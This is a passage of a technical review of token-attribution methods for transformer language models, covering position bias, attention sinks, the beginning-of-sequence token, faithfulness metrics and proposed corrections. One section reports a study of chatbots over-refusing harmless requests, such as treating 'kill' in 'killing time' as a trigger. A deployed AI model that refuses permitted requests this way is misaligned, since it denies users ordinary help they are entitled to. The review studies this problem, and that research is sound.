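The recency fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 in the early layers and grew with depth in all four models until the last word had nearly the whole score in the final layer. The primacy fraction was smaller and peaked in the early layers. It exceeded 0.25 in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo but stayed low in every layer of Phi-2. Fifty-word windows, tested on two of the stories, gave the same general pattern with lower scores in the middle.

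### A position is not a word

Vectors in later layers already mix information from several words, so the growth of recency with depth does not mean that the last word itself matters more. For the input "The capital of France is", the information needed for the answer starts in the vector at "France". Attention then copies it to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. From that layer on, layer conductance assigns the attribution to the position of "is", although the answer still depends on "France".

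In the final layer of any decoder-only model, the last position gets 100% of the score because the model computes the next-token logit from that position's vector alone. The derivative with respect to every other vector in that layer is therefore zero. This holds even if the model has random weights or its output depends mostly on the first word. The earliest layers are a better guide to which input words matter. In those layers, the last two words had 1.5 to 2 times the share they would get if the score were divided evenly among all words.

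### What scrambling the text can rule out

Rahimi and colleagues also shuffled all the words of one story and repeated the analysis. In each layer, the profiles for the natural and shuffled texts correlated above .99. They conclude that the profiles reflect the model's internal structure and not the text's content. They also take the result as evidence that the patterns are "robust rather than method-specific".

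Their conclusion about the text is sound, since grammar and meaning can't produce a profile that survives shuffling. But the result doesn't rule out an artefact of the method. If layer conductance always gave extra credit to the last position, it would do so on shuffled text too. The final layer shows such an artefact, since its profile is perfectly stable only because the definition fixes it.

Two profiles can also correlate above .99 and still have real differences at the start of the text. Suppose the last of ten words gets a share of 0.60 in both profiles. In the first profile, the first word gets 0.08 and each of the other eight gets 0.04. In the second, the first word gets 0.02 and each of the other eight gets 0.0475. The first word has twice the share of a middle word in the first profile and less than half in the second, yet the profiles correlate at .993 because the large peak at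 the end dominates the calculation.

Two further experiments would help separate the model's effect on the profiles from the method's. Running the method on untrained copies of the same models would show how much of each profile comes from the architecture and the definition of the score. Applying a deletion method to the same windows would show whether a different kind of measurement gives the same profile. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that other attribution methods may capture aspects that theirs does not.

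### Function words near the prediction

The profiles also differed by word type. In all four models, function words had a higher recency fraction than content words across most layers, and content words had a higher primacy fraction. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that function words matter most immediately before the prediction because they connect neighbouring words grammatically. This could well be how the models behave. If the last word is "the", the next is probably a noun or an adjective, whereas a "the" nine words earlier hardly helps to predict it.

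Each recency fraction divides a word type's scores at the last two positions by that type's total over all ten, so these results don't show that function words get higher scores than content words. Suppose the average scores of function words add up to 0.8 over the ten positions and 0.40 over the last two, while those of content words add up to 1.2 and 0.54. The recency fraction is then 0.50 for function words and 0.45 for content words, although content words score higher over the last two positions.

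With fifty-word windows, the differences between word types were significant only in the early layers, and that test did not include Llama. The comparison also leaves out punctuation such as commas and full stops.

### Why the causal mask favours early tokens

A calculation with three tokens shows how the architecture alone can produce a skew. Assume that each token divides its attention equally among all the tokens it can see. The first token then gives all its attention to itself, the second gives one half each to the first and itself, and the third gives one third to each of the three. Written as a matrix with one row per attending token, this is

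$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\ \tfrac13&\tfrac13&\tfrac13\end{pmatrix}$$

After one layer, the third token draws equally on all three. In the second layer, it again takes one third from each position, but the vectors there are already mixtures. The vector at the first position still comes entirely from the first token, half of the vector at the second position comes from the first token, and so does a third of the vector at the third position. The first token's share is therefore

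$$\tfrac13\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13=0.61$$

The second token's share is 0.28 and the third's is 0.11. Neither layer treats any token specially, but the first token reaches the last position by more routes than the others.

Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each token's vector to the output of the attention step. If these connections carry half of the signal, each layer mixes the tokens according to ½*I* + ½*A*, where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves every token unchanged. After two layers, the last position draws 0.32 from the first token, 0.24 from the second and 0.44 from the third, so the profile is now U-shaped.

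The shape depends on how many layers there are and how strongly each one mixes the tokens.

| Share carried by residual connections | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| None | 5 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Half | 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Half | 5 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 30 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

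These shares describe where information could come from if attention ignored content. They don't measure how much each token changes the output, but they are a more reasonable reference for a decoder-only model than an even spread. The calculation doesn't apply to the skews of BERT and ModernBERT on random labels, because encoder models have no causal mask.

### From three tokens to trained models

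Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, developed this kind of calculation into a general theory. They let the balance between attention and residual connections differ from layer to layer. With λₜ as the weight of attention in layer *t*, the mixing matrices are

$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)},\qquad P^{(T)}=R^{(T)}\cdots R^{(1)}$$

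The last row of $P^{(T)}$ gives each input token's share at the final position after *T* layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that each further layer of causally masked attention moves share towards the start of the text, and that stronger residual connections and a position encoding that favours nearby tokens both move it towards the end.

The proofs assume, roughly, that later tokens don't put more of their attention near the start than earlier tokens do. The models studied almost always met this condition when their attention was averaged over many texts. However, the condition does not guarantee a U-shape. In a counterexample with three tokens, the third gives 98% of its attention to the second, which ends up with a share of 84%.

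Herasimchyk and colleagues also answer a question left open by *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). According to Herasimchyk and colleagues, that paper proved that, without residual connections, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. Trained models do not show this collapse, even when they are deep. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that, if the model's weights stay within fixed bounds, whether the collapse happens depends on the sum of all the λₜ. If the sum stays finite as layers are added, later tokens keep part of their share, but if it grows without limit, the first token's share approaches 100%.

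Residual connections therefore don't prevent the collapse by themselves. With a constant λ of 0.1, the sum over layers is still infinite, and the table shows the first token's share rising from 0.30 after 10 layers to 0.70 after 30. By contrast, weights of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to no more than 1. The models in the study have 28 to 80 layers, so the theorem can't show which case would apply if they were deeper, but the same sum determines how far they have moved towards the collapse.

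### Comparing the theory with measured influence

To test the theory, Herasimchyk and colleagues first calculated λ for each layer from the size of the vectors before attention, the size of the update that attention adds, and the size of the sum. For example, if these are 10, 2 and 10.5, their formula gives λ = (10.5 + 2 − 10)/(2 × 10.5) = 0.12. They then predicted the average profile of each of ten models on each of three text collections (30 settings), using inputs of 256 tokens.

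They compared each prediction with a measured profile, which averages the vanilla gradient of the predicted next token's probability over about a thousand texts. The discrepancy between two profiles is the average distance that influence would have to move to turn one into the other, as a fraction of text length. The mean discrepancy over the 30 settings was 0.62 for attention without residual connections, 0.60 with λ fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured λ values.

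The attention-only prediction puts nearly all the influence on the first token. A discrepancy of 0.62 therefore means the measured influence lies, on average, about 62% of the way through the text. The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped.

Herasimchyk and colleagues repeated the comparison on one of the collections with a blank-out test, which doesn't use gradients. They set one embedding at a time to zero and recorded the change in the predicted token's logit. The mean discrepancy for the ten models was 0.64 without residual connections and 0.10 with the measured λ values. The gradient and blank-out profiles differed by only 0.06 on average.

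The agreement between gradients and blanking out is better evidence that position profiles describe the models than the shuffled story is. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while blanking out sets a whole embedding to zero, so saturation is unlikely to distort both in the same way. The two methods could still share other problems, and an all-zero embedding is unlike the inputs the models were trained on.

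The discrepancy is also a poor measure of error at the first token. Moving 20% of all influence from the first token to the next nine changes the discrepancy by only 0.004, because that influence shifts only a few positions out of 256. A theory could therefore predict the broad profile very well and still be badly wrong about the first token's score.

The architecture alone accounts for more of the profile in some models than in others. Five of the ten use ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers attention in proportion to distance. For these models, the researchers predicted attention from only the mask and the distance penalty, without any content. The predictions were still good, with discrepancies between 0.02 and 0.19. The other five use rotary encoding, which has no effect without content, so the researchers used the trained models' average attention instead. Those predictions may include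 patterns learned in training. In both cases, the λ values come from the trained models.

Herasimchyk and colleagues found causal evidence in an experiment on six of the models. They multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2 and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although four of the measured changes were too small to distinguish from zero. For example, weakening attention in BLOOM-7b1 lowered the first tokens' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, while the predicted drop was 1.21.

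The U-shape resembles "lost in the middle", a known weakness in which language models make less use of information in the middle of a long prompt. Herasimchyk and colleagues did not test whether the profiles predict performance on tasks that require this information.

### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its information content justifies. In decoder-only models it is usually the first token, often the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that many models place before the first word. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of attention heads.

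A common explanation for the high attention on the first token is that attention weights have to add up to 1. A head that attends to, say, earlier mentions of a name must still put its attention somewhere when there are none. The first token is always available, so heads can learn to put unneeded attention there. But this alone doesn't explain why the first token should be special.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the first token's special role to the causal mask. Later tokens average the vectors of several tokens, and averages vary less than single vectors. For example, the average of four unrelated vectors has a quarter of the variance of a single vector. The first token attends only to itself, so its vector is not an average and stands out from the rest. In Llama-2-7B, a few units in an early layer respond strongly to this difference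 and greatly enlarge the first token's vector. From the next layer on, the first token attracts attention.

The sink appears even with random tokens, so meaning can't be the cause. Li and colleagues also created a new sink at another position by preventing the token there from attending to earlier ones. Increasing the variance of that token's vector also created a sink, but making the vector longer did not. When they trained a model with attention weights that didn't have to sum to 1, the sink largely disappeared, which also supports the common explanation.

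### Attention received and influence on the output

An attention sink can receive most of the attention and add nothing to the output. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the sink, 5% to "great" and 5% to a comma. The value vectors of the sink and the comma contribute nothing, while that of "great" contributes 2 when it has full weight. The head then adds 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 to the output, all from "great", but a map of attention weights would highlight the sink.

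Removing the sink can nevertheless change the output considerably. The remaining weights must still add up to 1, so "great" and the comma each get a weight of 0.5 if nothing else changes, and the head adds 1.0 instead of 0.10. A deletion method would give the sink a score of −0.90, because the sink lowers the output by that amount. A method that treats the attention weights as fixed would give it zero. Both results are correct, since the sink contributes nothing itself but reduces the contribution of another word.

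A high score for the first token can be accurate even though the token carries no information. Its accuracy depends on whether the method counts only what the token's vector adds or also how the token affects the attention given to other tokens.

### When most of the score goes to BOS

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a very large skew towards BOS in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They studied neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward layers that follow attention. They chose 128 neurons at random from each layer, found the passages in 1,000 web documents that activated these neurons most, and attributed each activation to the input tokens. In the later layers, most of the attribution went to BOS.

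They suspect a connection with attention sinks, because neurons in later layers depend on attention for information from other positions. They leave BOS out of all their other analyses, which hides its share of the attribution, as dropping the start and end markers did in the random-label experiments. For example, if BOS has 60% of the attribution and a word has 10%, removing BOS raises the word's share to 25%.

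Their result concerns the activations of single neurons, on passages chosen because they activate those neurons strongly, so it doesn't show that BOS receives most of the attribution for the model's output. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so BOS's share includes what its own vectors add to the neurons but not its effect in reducing other tokens' influence.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, report much smaller numbers for the first token, which they call BOS. They collected errors made by Qwen3 models and explained the difference in logits between the wrong token and a correct alternative. For 23 errors that a heat map of the input could not explain, they examined Qwen3-0.6B layer by layer. They divided what arrives at the last position into contributions from BOS and from the other tokens, and a remainder from the last position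 itself. The ratio of the BOS contribution to the other two was about 0.15 in early layers and 0.27 to 0.36 in late ones.

These ratios are not shares of the total because their denominator leaves out BOS. If all three contributions count by their size, a ratio of 0.15 corresponds to a share of 13%, and ratios of 0.27 to 0.36 correspond to shares of 21% to 26%.

The smaller BOS contribution may partly result from comparing two tokens, which cancels whatever BOS adds to both. Suppose BOS adds 3.0 to the logit of the wrong token and 2.8 to that of the correct one, while a word in the prompt adds 1.0 to the wrong token and nothing to the correct one. BOS then accounts for 75% of the total added to the wrong token's logit (3.0 of 4.0), but 17% of the difference between the two tokens (0.2 of 1.2).

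Tan and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on BOS, but their example, a mathematics problem, doesn't support this. The contribution of BOS shrank from 0.145 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.041 in the 8-billion-parameter model, but the other two contributions shrank as well. The ratio of BOS to their combined size was 0.40 in the smallest model and 0.46 in the largest.

Several differences between these studies make their numbers hard to compare.

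| Study | What the scores explain | What receives the scores | Result for the start of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimi and colleagues | Logit of the next token | Vectors at each position, in every layer | First two of ten words above 0.25 in early layers of two models |
| Herasimchyk and colleagues, gradient | Probability of the predicted token | Input embeddings | Often higher than the middle |
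| Herasimchyk and colleagues, blank-out | Logit of the predicted token | Input embeddings, removed one at a time | Broad profile close to the gradient's |
| Arora and colleagues | Activation of a single neuron | Input embeddings | Most of the score on BOS in later layers |
| Tan and colleagues | Logit difference between a wrong and a correct token | Contributions to the last position, in every layer | Ratio of BOS to the rest from 0.15 to 0.36 |

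### How much of a first-token score can be true

No study has measured how much of a first token's score comes from the model and how much the method adds. The theory and the blank-out test make it likely that some of the excess at the start of a text comes from the model itself when the model is decoder-only. The profiles from Rahimi and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of the excess. In a ten-word prompt, a primacy fraction of 0.25 means that the first two words average 12.5% of the score each, instead of 10%. Position alone could therefore explain a heat map that gives the first word 13%, but the average profile is not enough to explain one that gives it 50%. In that case the word itself may be important, or it may be serving as an attention sink, as can happen when the software adds no BOS token.

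Replacing the first word of a prompt would help show whether a high score comes from its position or from the word itself. Suppose "Yesterday" has a high score at the start of a prompt. If "Today" and "Meanwhile" get the same score in its place and the prediction hardly changes, the score comes from the position. If the prediction changes a lot, the model is using the word.

BOS is easier to interpret because it is the same token in every text. When it comes first, it can attend only to itself, so at each layer its vectors are the same in every text and contain no information about the words that follow. Only the amount of attention they receive changes between texts. The contribution of BOS is therefore similar to the intercept in a linear regression, except that attention scales it up or down.

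A high BOS score may indicate that many heads had little to attend to, and in a comparison of two answers it may show which one the model favours by default, but it can't show which words in the text mattered. Tan and colleagues describe a wrong answer to a mathematics problem for which BOS contributed a great deal and the preceding reasoning very little. If that attribution is faithful, the model mostly fell back on a default answer, and a heat map without BOS would have omitted the main reason for the error.

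## Detecting and correcting the biases

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the scores researchers usually use to check an attribution method, may not reveal that the method is biased. Kamp and colleagues computed both scores for the classifiers they had trained with random labels, using the unique-punctuation texts. On BERT, the vanilla gradient was the most biased of the six methods for both positions and words, and its sufficiency and comprehensiveness were both 0.00. Every other method also had a comprehensiveness within 0.01 of zero, and no sufficiency score was further than 0.07 from zero, so the scores did not distinguish the vanilla gradient from the less biased methods.

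### Why the usual scores missed the bias

Kamp and colleagues swap the definitions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness in their text, describing sufficiency as the effect of removing the top token, but their formulas follow DeYoung and colleagues. Under these formulas, a sufficiency near zero normally counts as good and a comprehensiveness near zero as bad. Neither reading makes sense for a classifier at chance level, because it may output about 0.5 for the full text, for one token alone and for the other nineteen tokens, which puts both scores near zero.

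Comprehensiveness can penalise a wrong choice only if the chosen token matters less than another one. If removing any one of the twenty tokens changes the output by 0.01, a method that always picks the first token scores the same as one that picks evenly, so position bias does not lower the score. In a film review where removing "great" changes the output by 0.40 and removing a comma changes it by 0.01, a method that picked the comma because of its position would score 0.01 instead of 0.40. Kamp and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to models that failed to learn the task well.

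Averaging may also have hidden some effects. According to their text, they measured the probability of the correct label, and the labels were random. If removing a token raises the probability of class 1 by 0.2, it raises the probability of the correct label when that label is 1 and lowers it by the same amount when the label is 0, so even large effects would average close to zero. An average as large as 0.07 would then be very unlikely, so the software may have used a fixed class instead. With a fixed class, the vanilla gradient's effects could still cancel, because it ignores whether a token counts for or against the class. Averaging the absolute changes, and comparing them with those for randomly chosen tokens, would avoid this cancellation.

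Even a score that works is a single number for the whole test set, so it can't show where the errors fall. Splitting the results by the position of the top-ranked token would help. Suppose removing that token changes the output by 0.25 on average, but by only 0.02 in texts where it is the first token. Those first-token choices are then probably mistakes. The results can also be split by word class, and neither split needs extra runs of the model.

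### Unnatural test inputs

Measuring sufficiency also meant running these classifiers on a single punctuation mark, although every training text had twenty tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) examines how such inputs affect explanations and the scores used to evaluate them.

Hase and colleagues object that a model never learned what to do with text whose tokens have been replaced, so accidents of training decide its response. They are not convinced by the common complaint that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was missing or because the text looked odd. For one trained model, they argue, the cause is plainly the replacement of the tokens. Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word leaves just the mask token,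 which never appeared in that training. If the model gives "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive, and gives the mask 0.50 with one random seed and 0.90 with another, the word's importance is 0.48 with the first seed and 0.08 with the second. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but here much of it reflects the seed. This could be one reason why skews differ between seeds, at least for methods that alter the text.

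One remedy is to train on altered texts. Each training batch includes a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random and the label unchanged. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on altered texts rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the method of removing tokens made little difference. In models trained only on ordinary texts, accuracy fell least when tokens were replaced with mask tokens or attention to them was blocked. Zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did.

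The table shows their results for natural language inference, in percentage points. The Anchors method looks for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction. Random search tries many random subsets and keeps the one with the best score.

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, retrained model | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, retrained model |
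|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 48.9 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |

Lower sufficiency scores are better, so Anchors beats LIME on the ordinary model but loses to it on the retrained one. Random search found fragments that made the ordinary model slightly more confident than the full text did. On the retrained model, its best fragments reduced confidence by 15 points. A good score on an ordinary model can therefore come partly from fragments that happen to push the output to an extreme.

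Retraining produces a different model, though, and its explanations may not apply to the original. The remedy is therefore useful to people who are about to train a classifier, but not to those who have to explain one already in use. Hase and colleagues did not measure position or lexical bias, so it's unclear whether retraining reduces either.

### Removing tokens partially

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, leave the model alone and soften the test. They set a random part of each token's embedding to zero, in proportion to its attribution score $a_i$:

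$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i,\qquad e_i\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Each entry of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise. Soft sufficiency sets $q_i = a_i$, so important tokens keep most of their embedding entries. Soft comprehensiveness sets $q_i = 1-a_i$, so a token with a score of 0.9 loses about 90% of its embedding entries.

Erasing part of each word in proportion to its score addresses the problem with "great" and "the", where removing both words hides that only one of them mattered. A method that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 now erases more of "great" than a method that scores them 0.5 each, and should get the better result. But doubling every score also erases twice as much of the text, so methods are comparable only if researchers scale their scores in the same way.

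Zhao and Aletras evaluated their test by counting how often it rated a real attribution above random scores for the same text. Soft comprehensiveness did so in 52.9% of cases and ordinary comprehensiveness in 39.4%, while soft sufficiency did so in 46.2% and ordinary sufficiency in 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but choosing at random would reach 50%. Ties may explain part of this, because the formulas count any rise in probability as zero and a tie counts as a failure. The attributions may also be little better than random for some models. In either case, a test that barely separates real attributions from random scores is unlikely to detect a small bias, such as a mild preference for commas.

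### Measuring misplaced credit

A more direct test puts irrelevant text next to the evidence and measures where the score goes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, built 2,000 paragraphs for this purpose. Each consists of a passage from a story, then a passage that answers a science question, then the question itself. For example, a woman returns to her village after a storm, photosynthesis occurs mainly in leaves, and the question asks in which part of the plant it takes place. The attribution explains the first token of the model's answer. With scores scaled to add up to 1, the result is

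$$\mathrm{DSA}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{evidence}}s_i-\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{story}}s_j$$

DSA stands for Dependent Sentence Attribution. The researchers were testing their own method, HETA. It multiplies a token's share of the attention flow by a mixture of the output's curvature around the token's embedding and the change in the output when the token is masked.

| Method | GPT-J | Llama | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
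|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| ReAgent | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| HETA | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |

These numbers don't fit the definition. HETA's scores are never negative, so if they add up to 1, the difference can't exceed 1. Until somebody explains the scale, readers can use the table at most to rank the methods.

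The ordering is doubtful too, because the evidence always comes after the story. A method that favours late tokens would do well whatever they contained. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, has the lowest values, and one would expect the causal mask to bias it towards early tokens. Spreading attribution evenly over the tokens could also give a negative result. If the story has 65% of the tokens, the result is 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, which is close to the results for Integrated Gradients (IG).

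Putting the evidence first in half of the paragraphs would largely solve this problem. Suppose a method gives the evidence 80% of the score when it comes last and 40% when it comes first. The evidence then gets 60% on average, and its position raises or lowers that share by 20 percentage points. Testing only in the published order, with the evidence last, would have given 80% and hidden the effect of position.

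The test also assumes that the model used the evidence. A large model may already know that photosynthesis takes place in leaves, so it could answer from the question alone. The labels for the relevant words don't show whether the model used the passage, because two other language models produced them. Deleting the science passage and checking whether the answer's probability falls would show which paragraphs are suitable. Planted cues avoid this problem because the model can't know an invented cue from elsewhere.

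### Changing one word at a time

Among the proposed corrections, Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, changes the path that IG takes. Instead of moving all the words together, the sequential version moves one word at a time and keeps the others fixed, starting from the embedding of the mask token:

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)=(x_{ij}-\bar x_{ij})\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(\bar x^{\,i}+\alpha(x-\bar x^{\,i})\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\,d\alpha$$

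Here $\bar x^{\,i}$ is the real text with only word *i* masked, and *j* runs over the dimensions of the embedding. Enguehard notes that completeness now holds for each word separately:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)=F(x)-F(\bar x^{\,i})$$

A word's total score, before a final rescaling that is the same for all words, is the change in output from masking that word. This removes one possible source of lexical bias, because the score depends only on the outputs with and without the mask, and the length of the word's embedding can't inflate it by itself.

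The gradients are unnecessary if one only wants a score per word. For a sentence of 25 words, 50 steps per word take 1,250 gradient computations. Running the model once on the full sentence and once with each word masked gives the exact scores in 26 runs, without gradients. The difference in speed matters, since Enguehard reports about five days of computing for 2,000 full film reviews with BERT on one graphics card.

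Under saturation, this correction can bring back a bias that IG had removed. In the earlier example with two redundant words and a comma, masking either "great" or "superb" changes nothing while the other is still there. The sequential scores are therefore (0, 0, 0.05), and the comma ranks first, as it does under the vanilla gradient.

In Enguehard's experiments with three models and three sets of film reviews, the sequential version of IG had higher comprehensiveness than ordinary IG in seven of nine comparisons. On BERT with short film-review sentences, it scored 0.392 and ordinary IG scored 0.345. The tests masked the top 20% of words, which resembles what the sequential method itself computes, so it should have some advantage. Ordinary IG's score depended heavily on the baseline. Replacing the padding token with the mask token raised its comprehensiveness on the same sentences from 0.235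 to 0.345, while the sequential version stayed at about 0.39 with either. The sequential version was less stable for RoBERTa on full reviews, where it scored 0.291 with padding and 0.404 with the mask. Enguehard did not count top scores by position or word class.

### Explaining a difference between two outputs

Another correction changes the output being attributed instead of the path. A contrastive attribution explains why the model preferred one token to another by attributing the difference between their logits. IG and gradient × input are linear in the output, so an input token's contrastive score is its score for the first output token minus its score for the second. If a method adds the same amount to an input token's score for every possible output, that amount cancels, which is why a contrast can shrink the BOS token's share.

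However, subtracting one output's scores from the other's cancels only additive errors. If a long embedding doubles a token's scores for both outputs, it also doubles the difference. The vanilla gradient doesn't follow this subtraction rule because it takes the length of the combined gradient vector.

True contributions cancel in the same way. Suppose that in "The capital of France is", the word "France" adds 4.0 to the logit of "Paris", 3.5 to that of "Lyon" and nothing to that of "Berlin", while "capital" adds 2.0 to both "Paris" and "Berlin" and nothing to "Lyon". When "Paris" is compared with "Lyon", "capital" scores 2.0 and "France" 0.5. When it is compared with "Berlin", "capital" scores 0 and "France" 4.0. Both results are correct, but a heat map that doesn't name the alternative would be meaningless.

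Pramanik and colleagues criticise TDD, an earlier method that contrasts a target with an alternative, because its scores depend heavily on the chosen pair. The France example suggests that some of this dependence is unavoidable. The correct answer is a natural alternative when a user wants to know why the model made a particular mistake, but there is no natural choice when the user wants a general explanation of the output. The problem does not arise for a two-class classifier, because the log-odds are already the difference between the two logits.

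Contrastive scores take almost no extra computation, because software can compute the gradient of a difference in a single backward pass. Comparing the position profiles of plain and contrastive scores on the same prompts would show how much of a skew the subtraction cancels.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Attention weights cost nothing extra, because the model computes them anyway. In AT2, the method by which Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn how far to trust each attention head, a token's score is

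$$w_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(i)$$

where Attn is the attention that head *h* in layer ℓ pays to token *i* while the model writes its answer. To find the coefficients θ, the researchers block a random half of the tokens, on average, and record how probable the original answer still is. They choose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate with this probability as well as possible. Blocking works through the attention mask, so the other tokens keep their positions.

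Training AT2 took 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half as long as one run. On two instruction-tuned models and one reasoning model, AT2 predicted the effects of deletions better than average attention or gradients did.

A head that sends most of its attention to an uninformative token should get a small coefficient, since that attention doesn't help predict the answer. This could reduce the influence of attention sinks. But each head has only one coefficient, so if a head is useful for some tokens but also attends to a sink, the method can't remove the sink's influence without also losing the useful attention.

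AT2 is trained and mainly tested on deletions, so any bias in the deletions passes into its scores without lowering its test results. In a second, more independent experiment, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to discard irrelevant passages before a model answered a question. The answers improved more than with average attention or with 32 fresh deletions per question. This shows that AT2 can find useful passages, but provides little evidence about whether it ranks a comma correctly within a passage.

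### Leaving out the first token

Dropping the BOS token from a heat map is the simplest correction. It doesn't change the ranking of the remaining tokens, but it can make a weak attribution look strong if the software then rescales the scores.

Keeping the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in the integrated gradients (IG) baseline gives it a score of zero, and the other tokens' scores still add up to the change in output from baseline to input. If the software instead deletes the BOS score afterwards, the remaining scores no longer add up to that change, so the size of the deleted score is worth reporting.

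Neither approach helps when a model has no BOS token and uses the first word as its attention sink. Removing the first word from every heat map would hide the cases where that word mattered.

### Dividing by word frequency

The division by word frequency in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* is the most direct correction for lexical bias:

$$\mathrm{AdjIG}_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{\mathrm{freq}(x_i)^{\beta}},\qquad \beta=1$$

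The purpose was to find words that make chatbots refuse harmless requests, such as "kill" in a question about killing time on a flight. A smaller classifier learned to imitate each chatbot's refusals, and the three words with the highest adjusted scores went into new harmless prompts. The stated aim of the adjustment was to penalise common words and bring out content words.

If "the" makes up 5% of English words and "sneak" makes up five in a million, "the" is 10,000 times as frequent. With β = 1, it therefore needs an IG score 10,000 times as high to rank equally. Differences in embedding length could typically distort a score by perhaps 40%, so this correction is far larger than they would justify. With β = 0.1, "the" would need a score about 2.5 times as high.

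The adjustment would hide the only real cue in Zhou and colleagues' beer reviews, where the choice between "the" and "a" decided the label. If "the" had an IG score of 0.6, any word as rare as "sneak" with a score above 0.00006 would outrank it after the adjustment. The heat map would show plausible content words that had nothing to do with the label.

Rare word pieces may also rank too high. One of the frequent triggers in the study was "ians", a fragment that hardly ever occurs as an English word. It may really provoke refusals, for example as the end of a word for a nationality or religion, but dividing by its tiny frequency would push it up the list even if it didn't.

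The adjustment is defensible as a way of generating candidate prompts, because the researchers then checked whether the chatbots refused them, so a bad candidate wasted only a little time. The researchers did not test whether the adjusted scores were more faithful than plain IG, and the formula gives no reason to expect that they would be.

A less arbitrary way to discount common words is to ask how predictable each one is in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response *r* with its average probability over all the tokens *v* that could stand in position *i*, each weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt:

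$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v P(r\mid p_{i\to v})\,P(v\mid \text{rest of prompt})}$$

Suppose the response has a probability of 0.4 after "the" and 0.1 after "a". If the context makes the two words equally likely, the response's average probability is 0.25 and "the" scores ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.47. If the context makes "the" 95% likely, the average is 0.385 and the score is 0.04. Unlike division by frequency, this method lets "the" score highly where it carries information.

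But the response depended on "the" equally in both cases, since changing it to "a" cut the probability from 0.4 to 0.1 each time. A token that is 95% predictable can't score more than ln(1/0.95) = 0.05, however much the model relies on it. The method measures what a reader would lose by not knowing the word, not what would happen if the word were different. It is also slow, since the full calculation for a 30-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens covers 1.5 million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues tested it on seven prompts with small models, and suggest using only the most likely replacements in future.

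### Subtracting a null profile

The corrections so far require choosing in advance which tokens or positions to discount. One could instead measure the skew by running the attribution method on scrambled texts and averaging the scores at each position, then subtract these averages from the scores for a real text. None of the studies discussed so far tests this correction, so it is best regarded as a proposal. The randomisation test by Kamp and colleagues also uses a null comparison, but only to check whether skews are larger than expected by chance.

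Consider a text of two words, in which the first is an average word worth 0.5 and the second is "great", worth 1.0.

| | First word | "great" |
|---|---|---|
| Score in this text | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average at this position on scrambled text | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Score after subtraction | 0 | 0.5 |

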